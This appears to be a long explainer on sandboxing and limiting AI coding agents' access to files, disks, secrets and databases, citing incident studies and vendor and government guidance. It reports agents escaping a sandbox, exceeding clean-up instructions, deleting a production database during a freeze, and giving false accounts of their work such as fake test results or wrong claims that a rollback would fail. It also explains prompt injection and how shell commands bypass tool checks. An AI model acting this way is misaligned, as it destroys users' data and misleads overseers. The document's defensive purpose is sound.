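# Sandboxing and Limiting AI Agents' Access to System Resources

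## Agents, system resources and the controls between them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this on a developer's own computer, where they edit files and run commands. The access that lets an agent repair a program also lets it erase a disk, read a password file or fill the machine's memory. Developers therefore put limits between the model and the computer. The best known is the sandbox, an environment outside the model that restricts what a running program can reach. Other limits check commands against lists, withhold passwords, cap spending or keep old copies of files. Many of these ideas come from operating systems such as Linux, macOS and Windows, which share a computer's files, memory and devices among programs. Their designers have dealt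 with faulty and hostile programs for decades.

### The loop, the harness and the tools

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that output into actions. In its documentation, Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as OpenAI built it. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "read this file" or "run this command". The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can take hundreds of these rounds.

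When an agent opens a web page, the page's text is added to the same prompt as the user's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in something the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that harnesses offer two kinds of tools for working with files. Built-in tools handle common operations such as reading, writing and searching. The harness's own code carries out these operations, so it can check a file's location before acting. The shell tool passes a command to the shell, a program that runs text commands and can do almost everything the user can. In Codex, a call to the shell tool contains the command and, optionally, a working folder and a time limit.

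Built-in tools cover a fixed set of operations, and agents need the shell for other tasks, such as compiling, testing and installing libraries. But a check inside the file-writing tool does not apply to files that a shell command writes. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that a write the file tool blocked would succeed through the shell.

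### Why the agent has the user's privileges

The operating system treats an agent's harness like any other program the user starts. On Linux, every running program, or process, has a user ID and group IDs, which the kernel, the core of the operating system, uses to determine what the process can access. A new process inherits copies of these IDs from the process that started it, according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*. The harness, the shell it starts and each command the shell runs therefore all have the user's ID, and nothing in the IDs shows that a model chose the command. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the result: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

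Li and colleagues describe this as running "at ring 0", after the most privileged mode of a processor. The analogy slightly overstates the agent's privileges, since the kernel still denies the agent whatever it denies the user, such as changing system files without an administrator's password. On a personal computer, this restriction offers limited protection because most of what people would mind losing is their own documents, keys and logged-in accounts, which the agent can still access.

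Li and colleagues checked deployed agents for counterparts to 116 operating-system mechanisms from a textbook list. They judged that 11 had carried over intact and that 65 were missing, most of them protections. In their account, the gap arose because agent developers added files, processes and memory within about three years on the assumption that the model would cooperate, whereas operating-system designers assumed that a running program might be hostile and built each protection against a particular threat. The exact count depends on how one divides up the mechanisms, and it covers only the agent's interior, so a sandbox around the whole agent would not change it. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) propose that agent developers adopt the operating-system designers' assumption. They treat the model as an untrusted user and require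 the harness to enforce its rules even when somebody has manipulated the model.

### One command, from the model to the disk

Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove a project's build folder, which holds files that a compiler can regenerate. Six controls can affect the request before the agent deletes the files.

The first control is the prompt, which may contain an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything". Codex also adds a description of its sandbox and of when to request permission. Such text affects what the model is likely to do but doesn't change what the harness will carry out. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation of permission rules, which says that instructions shape what Claude tries to do, while Claude Code, the harness, enforces the rules.

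The model now emits a tool call with the command `rm -rf build`. At this stage the call is only text, and nothing has been deleted. The choice of tools is a second control, because a harness need not offer a shell. In Claude Code, a rule that denies the whole shell tool removes it from the model's context. A developer could go further and supply a single tool whose only function is to empty one fixed folder.

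If the shell is available, the harness can check each command against a command list, a set of rules that deny a command, allow it or send it for approval. In Claude Code, the deny rule `Bash(rm *)` blocks matching calls, and according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. However, the list checks the wording of the command, so this rule would not have stopped the agent from deleting the same folder with `make clean`, which in many projects runs the developer's own clean-up script.

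The fourth control is an approval prompt. Claude Code's Manual mode shows the user each file edit and shell command and waits for an answer. Recent versions start in Auto mode instead, where a second model, called a classifier, reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Both modes rely on judgement, and the quality of that judgement depends on whether the user or classifier has information about what `build` contains.

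Once the command has passed, the harness starts a shell, which reads the text and starts the program `rm`. `rm` cannot access the disk directly, so it makes system calls, which are requests to the kernel. All access to files, devices and the network goes through these calls. `rm` makes one for each file in the folder and one for each folder it has emptied. The fifth control, a sandbox, limits what these calls can reach. It allows deletions inside the workspace, the folder in which the agent is meant to work, and blocks deletions outside it, however the agent phrased the command. Designers also combine controls. Claude Code can let sandboxed commands run without approval, but Anthropic keeps the approval prompt for an `rm` aimed at the home folder, the root of the file system or other critical paths. Sandboxes also differ in which tools they cover. Codex's sandbox applies only to its shell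 tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must supply their own guardrails.

The file system comes last. The Linux man-pages' *unlink(2)* lists the reasons the kernel refuses a deletion, including a read-only file system, a file marked "immutable", and a process that lacks write access to the directory containing the file. Deleting a file removes its name from the directory, so write-protecting the file itself does not prevent deletion. If no reason for refusal applies, the kernel removes the name. If the file has no other names and no program has it open, the kernel also frees its space for reuse. The kernel has no recycle bin; desktop programs add that. The harness then appends the command's output, often empty after a successful deletion, to the prompt, and the model continues.

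Controls near the disk and controls near the user each lack information that the other has. A kernel check can identify the exact file a command will affect, but not whether anyone wanted to keep it. A user at an approval prompt knows what the task is for but has to guess the command's effect from a line of text. Checks at the system call have one structural advantage in that every route a command might take to a file passes through them, which is the first requirement for what security engineers call a reference monitor.

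### Least privilege and blast radius

The principle of least privilege, standard in computer security since the 1970s, is that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies even where nobody suspects an attack. For example, an agent deleting the build folder needs write access to that folder and the one containing it, but doesn't need access to the network, the user's photographs or the keys to a company's servers. An agent with the user's full privileges has access to all of these.

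Organisations rarely achieve least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which people and programs used 1% of the permissions they held. It also cites an experiment across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than the task needed in over 30% of cases.

Carelessness is only part of the reason agents get more permissions than they need. A general-purpose agent gets varied tasks, and a fixed set of permissions that covers all of them is too broad for almost any single task. After a task in the build folder, the developer may ask for a new library, which requires a network connection and perhaps access to a folder outside the project. If the permissions are narrow, the agent has to keep asking for more, and people tend to approve the requests so they can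 get on with their work. Parkinson and colleagues propose that agents start with a small set of permissions and borrow others for a limited time, with a penalty for borrowing that the model can take into account. They say it is still an open question how well this would work.

Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that least privilege is insufficient for agents even in principle. Permissions that look harmless one at a time can form a dangerous chain, and an agent with no access to some data may still have the authority to approve another agent's access to it. Such chains are a real danger, since an agent that can both read private files and send web requests can leak the files. But the objection applies mostly to reviewing permissions one at a time. Least privilege already rules out granting both permissions when a task needs only the files, though it doesn't help when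 a task needs both.

Least privilege limits what an agent can access, and the agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with that access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Either can change without the other. For example, an agent that issues 500 commands a day and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong will fail about once every 20 days. A failure would take a few minutes of recompiling to fix if the agent can write only to a folder of generated files, but it could destroy years of documents if the agent can write to everything its user owns. Better training might reduce failures to one every 200 days without reducing the damage each one could do.

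Anthropic reports that the likelihood of a failure has fallen steadily as models and safeguards improved, but that the blast radius, or the damage a failure could do, has grown because people give agents more access. A year before the report, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now calls that access routine. Attacks are also more likely to succeed when attackers can try repeatedly. On one prompt injection benchmark, roughly 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, compared with about 5–6% of cases when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts.

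### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the risks by origin into three categories.

- User misuse: a person tells the agent to run a destructive command without understanding it.
- Model misbehaviour: the agent does something harmful that nobody requested, as when Claude models got out of a sandbox in order to finish a task.
- External attackers: a file in a public code repository contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them.

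Anthropic is not sure that the second category will shrink as models improve. Stronger models misread situations and make obvious errors less often than weaker ones, but they are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, including paths around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

Some cases fit more than one category. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher posing as a colleague persuaded an employee to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The instructions came from an attacker but reached the model as a legitimate user's request, so a defence that looks for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect. Limits on access do not depend on identifying who originated an instruction. If a password never enters the sandbox, code inside the sandbox cannot send it anywhere.

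### Four kinds of restriction

Restrictions also differ in what they limit, and a setup that is strict in one respect can be wide open in another.

A restriction on operations forbids a kind of action, such as deleting files or formatting disks. A restriction on reach limits which files, machines or accounts the agent can act on. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, combines the two by letting a user share a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without deletion. Both kinds of restriction leave gaps. An agent confined to its workspace can still delete the source code beside the build folder, and a ban on deletion does not by itself stop a program from overwriting a file with nothing.

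Restrictions on quantity limit how much an agent may do of something it is allowed to do. Examples are the time limit on a Codex shell command and a maximum number of rounds in the agent loop. These limits matter because an agent can do harm through actions that are each unobjectionable, by starting too many processes or by running all night on a paid model. Providers usually bill by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. Li and colleagues compare an attack that drives up token use to denial of service on a machine without resource limits, with the difference that tokens also cost money.

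A restriction on permanence lets an agent act but keeps its actions reversible. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and built an experimental file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. With such a system, a mistaken `rm` on the wrong folder would do little harm because the originals would still be there. These protections can't reverse effects outside the machine. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's checkpoints cannot cover actions on remote databases or deployments, and restoring a file doesn't help if a stranger has already read a password in it.

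## Destructive operations and which ones to bar

Before barring an agent from dangerous operations, developers have to decide which operations are dangerous. Three tests work better than asking whether an operation deletes something, since agents routinely delete temporary files without harm and can ruin a file without deleting it.

- Reversibility: can anyone restore the earlier state, and at what cost?
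- Reach: how much can a single operation damage?
- Need: does the agent's task ever call for the operation?

An operation is destructive when it causes a loss that is hard to reverse, and it is worse when the damage is widespread. Barring an operation also prevents any task that requires it. Developers can simply bar an operation that does lasting, widespread damage if no ordinary task requires it. The decision is harder when ordinary tasks do require a destructive operation.

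Whether an operation can be undone also depends on the environment it runs in. Deleting a folder of source code is a nuisance if there is a copy elsewhere in Git, the program most developers use to record the history of their files, but it can destroy months of work if there isn't.

Six government cyber agencies have proposed a similar scheme in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood matters when an organisation decides whether to deploy an agent. It is less useful for choosing which operations to ban, because a rare mistake can still wipe a disk, and banning an operation that no task needs doesn't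 interfere with the agent's work.

### Destructive, unauthorised and risky

An operation is unauthorised if nobody entitled to approve it has done so, even if it destroys nothing. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not reverse. This wronged the customer, but the gym's staff could presumably put the name back. Conversely, a destructive operation can be authorised, as when someone selling a laptop asks an agent to format its disk.

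An agent's software permissions can allow an action that is not authorised. The six agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group.

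Risky operations may cause damage but usually don't. Installing a library, for example, can run code written by strangers. grith's *Destructive action*, the documentation of a filter that scores an agent's operations before they run, puts containers with privileged access to the host machine in this category. grith holds such commands for a person to review but never denies them, because automated build systems sometimes need them. Banning all risky operations would stop most software development, so they should be confined instead.

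### What agents have damaged

The best evidence on which operations cause harm is the set of 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues. The others came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The 290 reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61).

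The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits with a demonstrated attack path, and 83 as weaknesses without a demonstrated impact. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels themselves.

The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports where the answer was unknown. Writes accounted for 44% of the harmful operations, deletions for 39% and leaks of secrets for 17%. In 42% of cases the harm extended outside the project, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). About 40% of cases were unrecoverable, with total data loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, such as restoring from backups,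 and 31% were easy to repair.

In 68% of cases, the agent carried on after the damage as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in the remaining 11% it gave a false account, such as fake test results or made-up recovery steps. A safeguard that relies on the agent to report its own mistakes would therefore have missed most of these cases.

The causes overlap, so their counts add up to more than 290. The model contributed to 168 reports, the harness to 218 and the user's review of actions to 105. Most of the model's failures were mistakes, such as deleting files that the user had asked it to rename. Mistakes like this were involved in 130 reports, and prompt injection in 21. In the harness, a guardrail failed in 147 reports, and a fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task in 130. 80 users had approved everything in advance, and 31 faced an approval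 prompt that did not show what the command would do.

These figures are shares of reported harm. They don't measure how often agents cause harm, because nobody counted the sessions that went well. People are more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a file they quickly restored from Git, so the 40% probably overstates how often damage is permanent. Unnoticed losses bias the sample the other way. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, but people don't report losses they never notice. Security researchers supplied the cases in which the victim stayed unaware, most of which involved credential theft. The 218 may also be too high, since people who file an issue with a harness's developers tend to write about the harness.

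Writes outnumber deletions by only about ten reports at most, and a different sample might reverse that. Writes are still clearly a large part of the problem, and a list built around delete commands does not cover them.

### Formatting a disk and writing to it directly

Programs normally see a disk as files in folders. Beneath the file system, the operating system handles the disk as a block device, a long series of numbered blocks. The file system keeps tables in some of these blocks to record which other blocks belong to which file. Formatting the disk writes new, empty tables. Much of the old content may remain in its blocks, but the tables no longer point to it, and recovering it requires special software and may fail. A raw write puts data directly into the blocks and can overwrite both the tables and the files' contents.

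Raw writes to a disk are the clearest case for a ban. One command can overwrite everything on the disk, including the operating system, other users' files and any backup stored there. The usual protections don't apply, because they work on files. For example, a rule that forbids the agent to change anything in a folder of photographs takes effect when a program tries to open or delete something at that path. A program making a raw write instead opens a special file that represents the whole disk and writes at a numbered position, which bypasses the rule.

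File-level undo fails for the same reason. A harness that copies each file before editing it makes no copy, because writing to the block device doesn't go through a file edit. A file system that stages changes for review, such as the one Zhong and colleagues built, works one level above the blocks, so it doesn't stage the write either. Git's local history is a folder on the same disk and can be destroyed with everything else. A copy on another device would survive, but the dependable protection is to deny the agent access to the block device.

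Barring programs from bypassing the file system doesn't interfere with ordinary tasks such as editing code, running tests and analysing data, which never require it. Some other tasks do, such as writing an operating system to a memory card or preparing a new server's disk. In those cases, a person can run the one command themselves or give the agent a virtual machine whose disk holds nothing of value.

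Linux already enforces much of this ban. On a standard installation, only the administrator and members of a special group can write to a disk's device file, so an agent running under an ordinary account gets an error. An explicit ban matters most when agents run as administrator, as they may on servers, or in containers with privileged access to the host.

grith denies formatting commands and raw writes to block devices in every setting. Each such rule scores 9 points, which is enough for a denial by itself. The filter makes an exception for special files that are not disks, such as `/dev/null`, which discards whatever a program sends to it and which harmless scripts use constantly. But a program that opens the disk from its own code may escape grith's pattern matching, though not the kernel's refusal.

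Raw writes are the clearest case, but nothing suggests that they are the most common. Zhong and colleagues give no separate figure for them and describe the wiped drives in their collection as deletions.

### Recursive deletion

Recursive deletion removes a folder and everything inside it. The same command can delete a folder of temporary files or a home folder, depending on the path it is given, so a small mistake in the path can be ruinous. One agent in Zhong and colleagues' collection tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell interprets a bare `~` as the user's home folder, so the agent deleted that instead. In another report, misplaced quotation marks caused a command to wipe an entire drive.

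Agents need recursive deletion too often for a complete ban to be practical, but a policy can restrict where it starts. grith denies it at the root of the file system, in system folders such as `/usr` and `/etc`, in `/home`, and in folders where databases keep their data. A person must approve deletions of backups. Deleting a project folder adds nothing to the risk score, which is lenient because the folder may contain weeks of work not committed to Git. grith's developers accept that risk because they regard blocking ordinary development work as a bug.

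Checking the starting folder is not enough if it contains links to other locations. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The story relies on the developer's own Reddit post, which has since been deleted. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to make and test its repairs on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a test environment containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to other locations.

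SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes how the agent treated the junctions as real folders and followed them into the live files. The French site Developpez.com adds, in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, that the agent had written the faulty clean-up script itself. The deletion also removed the file contents stored in the local Git repository, so Git could still list thousands of the lost files by name but no longer had the data to restore them.

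A correct clean-up would have removed each junction and left its target alone. A restriction can guard against this mistake if it applies to each file's real location, after following any links, rather than to the path in the command. Here, a sandbox that checked real locations and allowed writes only to the test copy would have stopped the agent at the first live file.

### Overwriting and truncating files

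Overwriting replaces a file's contents, and truncating cuts the file short, often to nothing. Zhong and colleagues found agents that replaced source code with placeholder stubs, emptied files or substituted generated data for real data. This damage is easy to overlook because the file keeps its name and location. If the lost code was causing errors, those errors may disappear too, making the agent's work look successful.

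Coding agents mostly write files, so developers can't ban writing altogether. Lists of forbidden commands offer little protection, because nearly every useful program can overwrite something, including text editors, compilers and the shell itself. It is more practical to keep earlier versions of files and restrict where the agent can write. For instance, an agent that analyses survey data has to read the original responses and save its results, but has no reason to change the responses. The developer can make the folder of responses read-only and give the agent another folder for results.

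grith also protects certain places from writing. It denies writes, deletions and renames inside a database's data folder, and holds them for review in folders of backups. Renaming belongs with the other two because giving a file the name of an existing one can replace the existing file.

### Files that run later or hold the agent's restrictions

Some writes do no harm until another program reads the file. A shell runs the commands in its startup file whenever the user opens a terminal. Git can run scripts called hooks at moments such as just before it records a change. Agent harnesses also have hooks, as well as files that list which tools to start and which commands to allow. An agent that changes one of these files can make code run later outside its sandbox, or can loosen its own restrictions.

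Restoring such a file is easy, but it does not undo what the code did in the meantime. The damage can also spread to other computers. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that a malicious hook configuration in a shared repository can affect everyone who downloads a copy.

In its guidance, NVIDIA's AI Red Team considers it mandatory to block an agent from changing a harness's configuration files, even those inside the agent's own workspace. The harness should not let users approve such a change, so they have to edit the files themselves. The six agencies likewise advise organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

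Products enforce this unevenly. Zhong and colleagues found that Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent's built-in file tools write anywhere in the project by default. They attribute reports of changed editor security settings and overwritten credential files to permissive project access. Anthropic offers a sandbox runtime for Claude Code that blocks writes to Git hooks, shell startup files and several of the harness's configuration files at the top of the project. Other configuration files in folders the user has opened to the agent remain writable unless the user blocks them separately. On Linux, the runtime lists the files to block only at startup, so the list does not cover repositories that the agent creates or downloads during the session. Anthropic advises users to review whatever an unattended session has created.

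Developers sometimes want an agent to set up a hook or revise its own instructions. Under NVIDIA's rule, the agent can still propose the text, and the developer pastes it in. This takes about a minute, which is worth it to close a route out of the sandbox.

### Reading secrets

Reading a password file doesn't destroy anything, but it can't be undone. Even an innocent read can send the contents off the machine. For example, Claude Code transmits the files it reads to Anthropic or another model provider, whether or not it runs in a sandbox.

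The owner of a leaked key can limit further damage by cancelling it and issuing a new one, but only after learning of the leak. In 8% of the cases in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had noticed the harm, the user remained unaware. Leaked private letters and medical records can't be cancelled and replaced as a key can.

NVIDIA notes that developers' machines hold secrets in many places, including configuration files inside the project. An agent may need one of them, such as a key for fetching code from a company's server, but it rarely needs them all. A ban with named exceptions therefore makes sense for secrets. NVIDIA's scheme supports this by letting the agent read one specified key while blocking access to the rest of the folder.

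### Build folders, dropped tables and requested clean-ups

A policy should allow an agent to delete a build folder, provided that the folder contains only generated files. Developers need this operation often, and the loss is easy to reverse and confined to one folder. The fact that Git ignores a file doesn't mean that anyone can recreate it, because developers usually tell Git to ignore build output but also tell it to ignore password files and large data sets.

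Database migrations are harder to rule on, because the right answer depends on which database the script is connected to. A migration is a script that changes a database's structure to match a new version of a program, and the developer may intend it to drop (delete) a table. If that happens on a test database, the developer can reload the sample data, but on the production database, which holds the customers' real records, the same command may destroy data that exists nowhere else.

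grith tries to tell the two apart by name. It holds a command that drops a table for review, but denies it if the command contains a word such as "prod" or "live", or the address of certain cloud database services. This catches clearly labelled systems. If a company has called its production database "customers" and runs it on its own server, the command only goes to review, where the person has to know what "customers" is.

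A dependable separation between development and production has to exist outside the command. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor building an application with Replit's coding agent, reported that the agent had deleted his production database during a freeze he had imposed on changes. The agent told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but it worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. Separate databases protect the live data even when the agent ignores an instruction, as it did here. A later account, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season.

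A user who asks for a clean-up authorises some deletion but rarely spells out the limit. In the Claude Code case of September 2026, InternetUA reports that the agent deleted about 55,550 files, more than seven times the roughly 7,300 it was supposed to delete. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to delete only the files it had created but deleted all the project's code. They also describe a Cursor user who switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

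A destructive command can look routine. Zhong and colleagues also tested four agents on 11 small projects in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. One clean-up script also deleted documentation and backup files, and one data migration emptied the data files. Claude Code and Copilot each let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks, and Gemini in nine. Codex asked for permission to run the commands outside its sandbox, but its prompt showed only the command, not its effects. These agents used models from early 2026. Newer models may read scripts more carefully before running them, but three of the tasks used compiled programs with no source code to read.

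When a user requests a clean-up, the agent should have permission to delete only a specific set of files. The agent can list the files it intends to remove, with a total, and a user who expects 7,300 files will notice a list of 55,000. The list only helps if the agent correctly works out what its script will delete, which the agent in the September case had not done. Moving the files to a holding folder before deleting them also protects against that error, as long as the script moves the links themselves and not the files they point to.

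### What published policies deny and what they send for approval

The policies of grith, NVIDIA and the six agencies all ban some operations outright and require a person's approval for others, but they differ on which operations to ban.

| | grith | NVIDIA | Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Formatting, raw disk writes, recursive deletion of system folders, dropping production databases | Changes to agent configuration files; access to critical files on a company-wide denylist | Agents changing their own privileges |
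| Ask a person | Dropping or emptying tables outside production, deleting backups, starting privileged containers | Anything that no other rule covers, such as most writes outside the workspace | System resets, deletion of critical records or logs, outgoing network traffic |
| Allow | Deleting project or scratch folders, read-only database queries | Reading and writing in the workspace, apart from configuration files; specific exceptions | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |

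grith's filter lists what to stop and gives everything else a score of zero. NVIDIA does the reverse, listing what to allow and requiring approval for the rest. The difference shows when an agent does something that nobody anticipated. An unfamiliar program that erases files outside the workspace may match none of grith's patterns, whereas under NVIDIA's policy it has to stop and ask. grith interrupts less often in return. NVIDIA's approach also leaves ordinary files in the workspace exposed.

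The agencies name no particular commands, and their advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is stricter than much current practice. Their most useful addition is that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They also recommend quarantining any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and running agents where they have no write access to logs. Deleting a log can remove the only record of what else the agent did, even if the organisation loses little other data.

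User approval works best when the user has information that the software lacks, such as whether a database is still in use. It adds little for an operation that is almost always wrong, and a tired user might click "yes". NVIDIA therefore wants company-wide denials to hold even if the user approves the action, and wants the harness to require new approval each time for any other action that would breach the sandbox's limits. If approvals carried over, a user who permitted one legitimate edit to a shell startup file would also have permitted the next edit, which may come from an attacker.

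## Prompt rules, command lists and approval prompts as controls

A ban on formatting disks protects a system only if some mechanism enforces it. Short of a sandbox, developers commonly write the ban into the prompt, build it into a single tool, match commands against a list, or ask the user or a second model for approval. Each method stops some mistakes, but it is harder to know which will still work when the model errs or an attacker has planted instructions in its prompt. Computer security has had a test for judging such controls since 1972.

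### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's view that no system on the market could do this safely. Designers had built these systems' controls to contain accidents, but a legitimate user who could write and run programs could take over the operating system and read everything on the machine.

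The panel's remedy was the reference monitor, which checks every access by a program against a record of what that program may do. The record can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells. An agent's row might contain "read, write" in the workspace column, "read" in the columns for the system's libraries, and nothing in the disk device column. Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism.

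- Always invoked: every access goes through the check. If some programs can skip it, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- Tamper-proof: the programs under the check cannot alter it.
- Verifiable: the mechanism is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Without the third requirement, nobody can know whether the first two hold. Anderson pointed out that when a team hired to break into a system finds no way in, the system's security is still unknown. One of the report's examples was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own memory. The operating system suspended that confinement while it handled input and output for a user, so the check was not always in force. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big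 to verify.

The criteria apply only to the mechanism, so a monitor that meets them can still enforce a bad policy. Anderson also assumed that the system knows who is making each request, which is a shaky assumption for agents because their commands carry the user's own ID.

### Rules in the prompt

The easiest control to add is a sentence in the prompt, such as "never change anything in the survey folder". Li and colleagues graded 11 types of agent defence by Anderson's criteria, and prompt rules met none of them. The model may produce a forbidden tool call anyway, and a prompt injection can override the rule. The rule's effect also depends on a neural network that nobody can fully inspect, so checking its wording cannot verify that it will work.

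More elaborate versions did little better. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it, also met none of the criteria. Training a model to rank its developer's instructions above text from other sources partly met the criterion of being hard to bypass and met neither of the other two.

Prompt rules also fail when nobody is attacking. In 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the model had not followed an instruction. In 28 of those, the harness had dropped the instruction from the prompt when shortening a long conversation, so a better model could not have followed it either.

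Prompt rules are still worth writing. A model told that the survey folder is off limits can plan its work around the folder instead of trying to open it and being denied access. Some instructions, such as "keep the tone of the old documentation", can only go in the prompt because no program can check them.

### The argument for enforcement outside the model

The case for putting a control outside the model has four premises.

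1. The harness acts on the model's output, so a rule in the prompt can protect a file only by changing that output.
2. The output depends on the whole prompt, including files, web pages and command results that other people may have written.
3. No known method makes a model obey a rule whatever else the prompt contains, and nobody can list in advance the prompts on which it will disobey.
4. A control against errors and attacks has to work even when the model's output breaks the rule.

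The control must therefore act on the model's output before that output reaches the file, in code that the output cannot change.

The first two premises describe how agents are built. The third is a claim about current technology that further research could overturn. The fourth is a choice of standard, and someone with a good backup of every file might accept a rule that nearly always holds.

The main objection to the third premise is that better models break rules less often, so perhaps a good enough model would make outside checks redundant. There is evidence that models are improving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports results from Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. With permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest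 models, and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran with full access. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so they were new to all the models tested.

Making an agent more obedient lowers the likelihood of harm but doesn't reduce the damage a failure could do. For the same access, a failure rate 200 times lower means an expected loss 200 times lower, which may be enough for an agent that tidies a folder of holiday photographs. It isn't enough for a company that couldn't survive losing its production database once. The measured rate also covers only the attacks that the testers tried, and an attacker can look for others. The reduction in expected loss disappears if the owner responds to a more reliable agent by giving it access to something 200 times as valuable.

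The objection shows that training and prompt rules have some value, but only a restriction on access sets an upper limit on damage. The argument also doesn't settle which outside control to use. Li and colleagues stress that being outside the model is not enough, since a check covers only the accesses that pass through it.

### Checks inside one tool

The harness's own file tool is a good place for a precise check because it has the exact path it is about to open. When that path goes through a link, Anthropic's file rules for Claude Code check both the path the agent requested and the file it leads to. A deny rule applies if it matches either one, while an allow rule applies only if it matches both. A link inside the workspace therefore can't give the file tools access to a forbidden file elsewhere.

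The first criterion is the problem, because an agent can also reach the same file through the shell. Claude Code also applies its file rules to shell commands it recognises as reading or writing files, but the rules do not apply to a script that opens files itself.

Removing the shell closes the gap. Anderson described a similar arrangement for the insecure computers of 1972. An organisation could offer a secure database query service on one of them if the service checked every reference to the data and users could do nothing except send queries. An agent with a file tool but no shell or other way to run programs is in the same position as those users. It can't compile or test software, but it can still sort invoices or answer questions about a set of documents. For that kind of work, a check inside the file tool covers every access the agent has. The code for the check can be short enough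 to verify, and the check is tamper-proof if the agent can't edit the settings that hold the rules.

### Command lists and their order

A coding agent needs the shell, and there the usual control is a command list. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, give a formal definition. A deny rule *r* is a predicate, meaning a function that returns true or false, over a command and its arguments:

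*r* : *C* × *A*ⁿ → {true, false}

Here *C* is the set of available commands, *A* is the set of possible argument strings, and *n* is the number of arguments. A denylist is a set of such rules. It blocks a command *c* with arguments *a* if *r*(*c*, *a*) is true for at least one rule in the set. An allowlist has the same form, and the two together sort every command into one of three outcomes:

- deny, if any deny rule is true;
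- allow, if no deny rule is true and some allow rule is;
- ask, in all other cases.

Suppose the denylist blocks commands that start with `git push`, which uploads changes to a shared server, and the allowlist allows commands that start with `git`. The agent can run `git status` without the user's approval. The harness refuses `git push`, even though it also matches the allow rule. The harness prompts the user for approval before running `npm install`, which matches neither rule.

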